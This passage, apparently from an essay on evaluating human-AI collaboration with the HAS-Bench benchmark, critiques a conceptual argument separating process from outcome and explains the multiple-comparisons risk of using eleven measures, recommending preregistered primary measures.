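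Their argument is conceptual and has no data. They picture a task as a disc, with progress as the distance from the centre and the choice of solution as the direction. They infer that process and outcome are separate because distance and direction are independent, but that independence follows from how they drew the disc. The shared-workspace results are better support for the separation, since initiative entropy and performance sometimes moved in opposite directions.

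A sceptic can object that more measures give researchers and companies more chances to find a flattering result. HAS-Bench has five outcome measures and six process measures. If two systems were identical and the 11 measures were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

Testing each of the six kinds of task separately would give 66 comparisons, and the chance would be about 97%. Real measures overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a company could still advertise whichever measure favoured its product.

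This is a good reason for researchers to limit the claims they make from process measures. It is still worth collecting them, because the success rate alone would have made GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 look the same in coding. Researchers can name one outcome measure and one or two process measures before they see the data, publish the others too, and treat any surprising difference as something to test again with new users.
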